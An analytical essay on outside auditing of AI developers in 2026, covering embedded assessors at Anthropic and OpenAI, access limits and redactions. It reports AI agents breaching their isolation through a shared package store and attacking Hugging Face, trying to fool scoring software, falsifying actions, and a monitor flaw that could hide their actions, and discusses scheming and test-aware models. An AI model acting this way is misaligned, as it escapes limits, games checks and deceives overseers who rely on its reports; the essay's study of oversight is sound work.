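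A developer's refusal of an auditor's request can be evidence of carelessness without being conclusive. Suppose, for illustration, that careful developers refuse a particular request 20% of the time, to protect trade secrets, and careless ones refuse it 60% of the time. A careless developer is then three times as likely to refuse as a careful one. An auditor who initially thought the developer equally likely to be careful or careless would, after a refusal, be 75% confident that it is careless. That is a good reason to do more testing, but it is far too weak to justify a public accusation.

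When a developer withholds evidence, the auditor should report what the developer refused to show, what reason it gave, and which claims the auditor can't support as a result. A regulator can go further by making access a legal duty and treating an unjustified refusal as a violation, so that it doesn't have to guess what the developer was hiding.

Withdrawal works badly if nobody hears about it, because the developer can hire another auditor. The IAASB notes that auditors who withdraw may have a legal or professional duty to tell regulators or the company's owners. Contracts for AI audits should include a similar duty and let the auditor tell the public that it withdrew because the developer restricted its access.

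## How much access auditors need, and what they got in 2026

In 2026 a few outside assessors went beyond testing AI developers' models and began working inside the companies. An embedded assessor spends weeks or months inside a developer, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to host embedded assessors, and by late November both had made agreements, but the terms differed considerably.

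### Why tests of the finished model aren't enough

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes the most detailed argument for letting outsiders examine training. It concerns "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo argues that scheming in a finished model will go undetected only if the model both avoids visible misbehaviour while its developers are watching and reasons in ways they can't understand well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances.

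A model might meet both conditions at the end of training but not halfway through. For example, a half-trained model might write that it is following the rules only to avoid correction. More training could remove such statements without removing the motive. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify looking for it then.

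Apollo describes three ways to look, which need increasingly sensitive or unusual information:

- Test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. The developer can run the auditor's tests and return the answers, or let the auditor question the checkpoints directly and follow up on anything odd.
- Inspect the training data, including the example answers the model imitates, the tasks it practises on, the scoring rules and the records of its attempts. A checkpoint test can reveal that a model deceives people in the test, but only the training records can reveal whether deception earned it rewards.
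- Review the developer's decisions. Developers who see bad behaviour during training often adjust the training until it stops. Each fix may be sensible, but a developer that keeps adjusting until the model's reasoning looks harmless may end up with a model that has only learned to look harmless.

Apollo published this on July 5, a few days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo was worried about hidden motives that tests would miss, but the attack supports a different argument for access, which is that a test before release can't prevent harm from a model that is never released. The agents did damage during an internal test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

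The agents in that case got around their isolation through a shared store of software packages that wasn't designed to keep users apart. An assessor who could examine the test infrastructure might have noticed this weakness beforehand, but could not have found it just by sending questions to the model.

Assessing a training run needn't delay a release, because assessors can work during training. But Apollo concedes that nobody knows how to test properly for scheming even with perfect access, since nobody has yet seen a real schemer. Developers are reluctant to give access before good methods exist, though assessors need access to develop those methods. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with data from a short stretch of training in which a model's behaviour changed noticeably.

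### Why developers limit access

Developers worry that assessors will reveal their trade secrets, which is reasonable when the assessors also work with their rivals. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the information companies most want to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions.

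Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk from secrets that can be stated in a sentence. Training data mostly belong to the first group. A developer can let assessors analyse them on its own machines and limit how much data leaves those machines. A new training method is much harder to contain, because an assessor who has heard about it can't forget it. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

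Security is another reason to limit access, since attackers can target anyone who has it. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A public report on weaknesses in a developer's monitoring could also help an attacker or an AI agent evade it. Developers have a strong case for withholding such details until they have fixed the problem.

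Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too, since they need to keep their test questions private for the tests to stay valid. An embedded assessor who works on the developer's computers may have to expose those questions to the company they are testing.

OpenAI also says that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled, and the Frontier Model Forum describes the field of third-party assessment as relatively nascent. The lack of settled standards is a good reason to start with a pilot, but a weaker reason to start with a narrow one, because METR had already published a proposal in October, a month before OpenAI announced its agreements. According to Reuters, METR asked developers to allow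 private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

Most of these concerns are about what leaves the company, so developers can often deal with them by controlling what assessors take away and publish. Restricting what assessors see is more damaging, because they can't judge the importance of something they don't know about.

### Six days inside OpenAI

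METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an unusually candid account of audit work at a developer. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

OpenAI originally gave the investigators two days at the end of July. It invited them back for two more in early August, to clear up questions about how it had put the data together, and another two in mid-August, after they noted that the data were incomplete. The extra visits mattered because the investigators had at first taken the word "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a stage of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had organised much of the work.

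Their main evidence was over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. To read every transcript during the six days on site, each of the three investigators would have had to finish about 72 extremely long transcripts a day. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, who wrote that these agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

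Auditors will probably have to rely increasingly on AI models to read agents' transcripts, since developers run far more agents than people can supervise. If those models are the developer's own, they may share blind spots with the agents under investigation. An auditor can estimate how much the models miss by having people carefully read a random sample of transcripts, and by planting known misbehaviour in others.

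Despite these weaknesses, the investigation corrected an important part of the story. After studying the transcripts, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it, whereas The Decoder had reported that their goal was to steal the test's solutions. Hiding the answers more securely would do little to stop agents from tampering with whatever checks their work.

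The investigators also stated what they hadn't covered. Their data left out a small fraction of the agents' communication. They weren't asked to assess OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, earlier incidents during training, or a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. They therefore investigated the agents much more than the company, and a regulator can't judge from their work whether OpenAI's managers responded well.

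METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Refusing fees doesn't remove the pressure to stay on good terms with a developer when an assessor needs its invitation. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions.

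A separate pilot at OpenAI overlapped with this investigation. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

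The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. This is good evidence that inside access is useful, because an outsider without the code would have struggled to find such a flaw. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary.

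### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The six don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, but Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when there is a strong enough reason. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

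METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* confirms. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report earlier, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, so these terms are a clear improvement.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for its assessors, and only METR is in the highest. Assessors in the middle tier will get less access than METR but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

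Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. It also notes that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture would be ineligible by that standard. Its reports could still contain useful findings, but they shouldn't count for much as independent assurance.

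OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms in detail:

- Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
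- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Goodfire's job is closer to consulting than auditing, as Mowshowitz also observes. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but someone else should judge the results. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which counts in favour of its independence.

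The table compares the Hugging Face investigation with the most extensive arrangement at each company.

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Three people, six days on site | Six people, from October | Six people, four months |
| Scope | Agents' behaviour between June 26 and July 13 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models could subvert control without detection |
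| Access to staff | Staff answered questions | Staff may talk to METR much as they would to a colleague | Approved staff, and others once OpenAI is involved |
| Internal messages | The agents' messages, not the employees' | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk teams | No access to Slack |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free model use | None | Unclear |
| What the developer can redact | Any non-public information | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
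| What the assessor can say about limits | Whether OpenAI redacted anything important | That it considers a redaction excessive | How redactions and missing statements affect its conclusions |

The entry for payment to METR at Anthropic follows from METR's policy of taking no compensation for its risk assessments.

METR's access at Anthropic is much broader on paper than Apollo's at OpenAI, but six people can't examine everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs warns that a team this small will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice. Bank examiners also work for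 a government that can compel a bank to cooperate, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

Few results were available by the end of November. On November 23, METR's list of publications had no report labelled as the work of its embedded team at Anthropic. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish described METR's November review of research automation as separate from the embedded programme, according to ETV Bharat. Apollo had just begun its four months at OpenAI.

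### What could support or defeat Apollo's four claims

Apollo has listed the four claims it will examine, which makes its assessment a good test of how much access an auditor needs. Each claim requires different evidence, and "subversion" needs a written definition before anyone looks at the data. Apollo plans one report on the incentives in training and another on the other three claims.

**Training did not incentivize subversion.** To support this claim, Apollo would need to search the training records thoroughly and find no pattern of the model earning rewards by deceiving people or evading oversight. A small random sample wouldn't be enough. If a model made 10 million attempts at its training tasks and earned a reward for subversion in 100 of them, a random sample of 10,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of including any of those 100. Apollo would therefore have to use AI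 readers to search for suspicious cases.

A scoring rule that repeatedly rewarded cover-ups would disprove the claim. A weaker incentive spread across hundreds of tasks would be harder to find, because no single task would look wrong. Apollo could compare checkpoints to see whether subversive behaviour rose after a particular stage of training. It would also need to review how OpenAI responded to warning signs, since OpenAI may have trained the model to hide them. OpenAI has agreed to provide selected checkpoints, relevant data and records of its interventions. The usefulness of this access depends largely on who selects the material.

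**Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion.** One clear case of subversion that Apollo can reproduce would disprove this claim. Supporting it is harder and would require Apollo to report how often its tests catch models deliberately trained to subvert their developers.

The tests must also be realistic enough that the model doesn't detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that because of this problem, evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internals. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence of how the model behaves in the tests than of how it behaves elsewhere.

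To support the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, an auditor would need nearly complete logs of what the models did inside OpenAI and proof that the monitoring works. One recorded attempt would disprove the claim, even if the attempt failed. Logs from before August that show no attempts are weak evidence, because METR and Redwood found that agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the monitor as it stood on July 21.

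The claim also needs a list of the models and dates it covers. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated from the Hugging Face attack contained falsified actions. If hacking tests count as internal use and the July models are on the list, the claim is already false. OpenAI and Apollo could exclude the hacking tests or the July models, but readers should know if they did.

The claim that reasoning behind subversion would be detectable is about what would happen if a model tried to subvert its developer, so a year of clean logs is little evidence about it. Apollo could instead run models trained to subvert their developers and check whether OpenAI's monitors flag anything in their written reasoning. If a model carried out complicated sabotage without writing anything suspicious, that would show that the claim is false, at least for models like it.

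The Hugging Face transcripts are mildly encouraging because many agents openly wrote their reasons for joining the attack. But investigators can only quote the reasoning they detected, so these examples can't show how often a model conceals its plans.

The claims also depend on one another. If subversive reasoning isn't reliably detectable, clean results from tests and internal logs are much weaker evidence.

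### Approved staff lists and missing messages

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Critics say the November agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages.

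Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. So an employee can't easily report a problem through Apollo without telling a manager.

Even if OpenAI draws up the list of approved interviewees honestly, the list can leave out everyone who knows about a problem. Suppose 500 employees work on a system, five of them know about a serious flaw, and OpenAI approves 20 for interviews. If it picked the 20 at random, the chance of including at least one of the five would be about 19%. If it picked people with a good general knowledge of the system, the chance could be higher or lower, but Apollo couldn't tell which. An auditor should be able to choose whom to interview from a full list of staff, for the same reason that it should choose which releases to check.

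OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list. It also has a process for giving formal statements about things assessors learn informally. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it in such a statement or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken, and a publishable finding should rest on more than one person's recollection. But it also lets OpenAI keep a true but embarrassing account out of the report if there is no other evidence for it.

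Internal messages could often supply that other evidence. If an engineer says the team knew about a flaw in June, messages from June can confirm it. But Slack also contains trade secrets, legal advice and gossip, so OpenAI has reasons not to open all of it. OpenAI could compromise by letting the assessor search for messages about a specific incident or control. Lawyers would remove privileged material and record how many messages they withheld.

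Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reports further restrictions. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

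METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than METR proposed in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive." The proposal called for access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the agreed access. The largest run is a sensible place to start because it probably produces the most capable model, but good results there would be only weak evidence about OpenAI's other models.

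OpenAI added to the doubts by dismissing three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards they worried that the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

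The dismissals could make audits less informative. Assessors rely on insiders who know where the important records are, and employees who suspect that helping assessors hurts their careers will probably volunteer less. But the dismissals don't prove that OpenAI wants weaker scrutiny, and Korbak has obvious reasons to be critical of his former employer.

OpenAI says it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. This is plausible, because its terms have already improved in one respect. In the monitoring pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, whereas Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

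### Why assessors need to publish what they couldn't see

If an auditor of an AI developer never sees the records of a dangerous training run, later harm is unlikely to reveal the gap. Readers' only warning may be the auditor's own account of what it didn't see.

Readers cannot judge an auditor's finding of no problems without knowing how much the auditor examined. If a model tried to disable its monitoring once last year, an auditor who examined a random tenth of the logs would have at most a 10% chance of finding the attempt.

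If an auditor has the right to disclose limits, readers also learn something when it reports none. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring because METR was free to write something different. The summary of the monitoring pilot doesn't offer the same reassurance.

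Developers have more reason to grant access when a refusal will appear in the report. If OpenAI declines to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the audit's conclusions. OpenAI then has to weigh the embarrassment of confirming the information against the suspicion that a public refusal would cause.

Auditors should judge redactions systematically, as METR (2026) did in March when it assessed Anthropic's redactions from the sabotage report against four criteria, including scope. Auditors could also report how many passages the developer removed, which conclusions depended on those passages, and whether they agreed that the passages had to be secret.

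Even when readers know that a developer redacted the most important data, they still have to trust the auditor's conclusion without seeing that evidence, or ignore the conclusion. A government could reduce this problem by having a few officials with suitable security clearance read the full report. Illinois won't do this under its new law, because the state receives the same redacted copy as the public.
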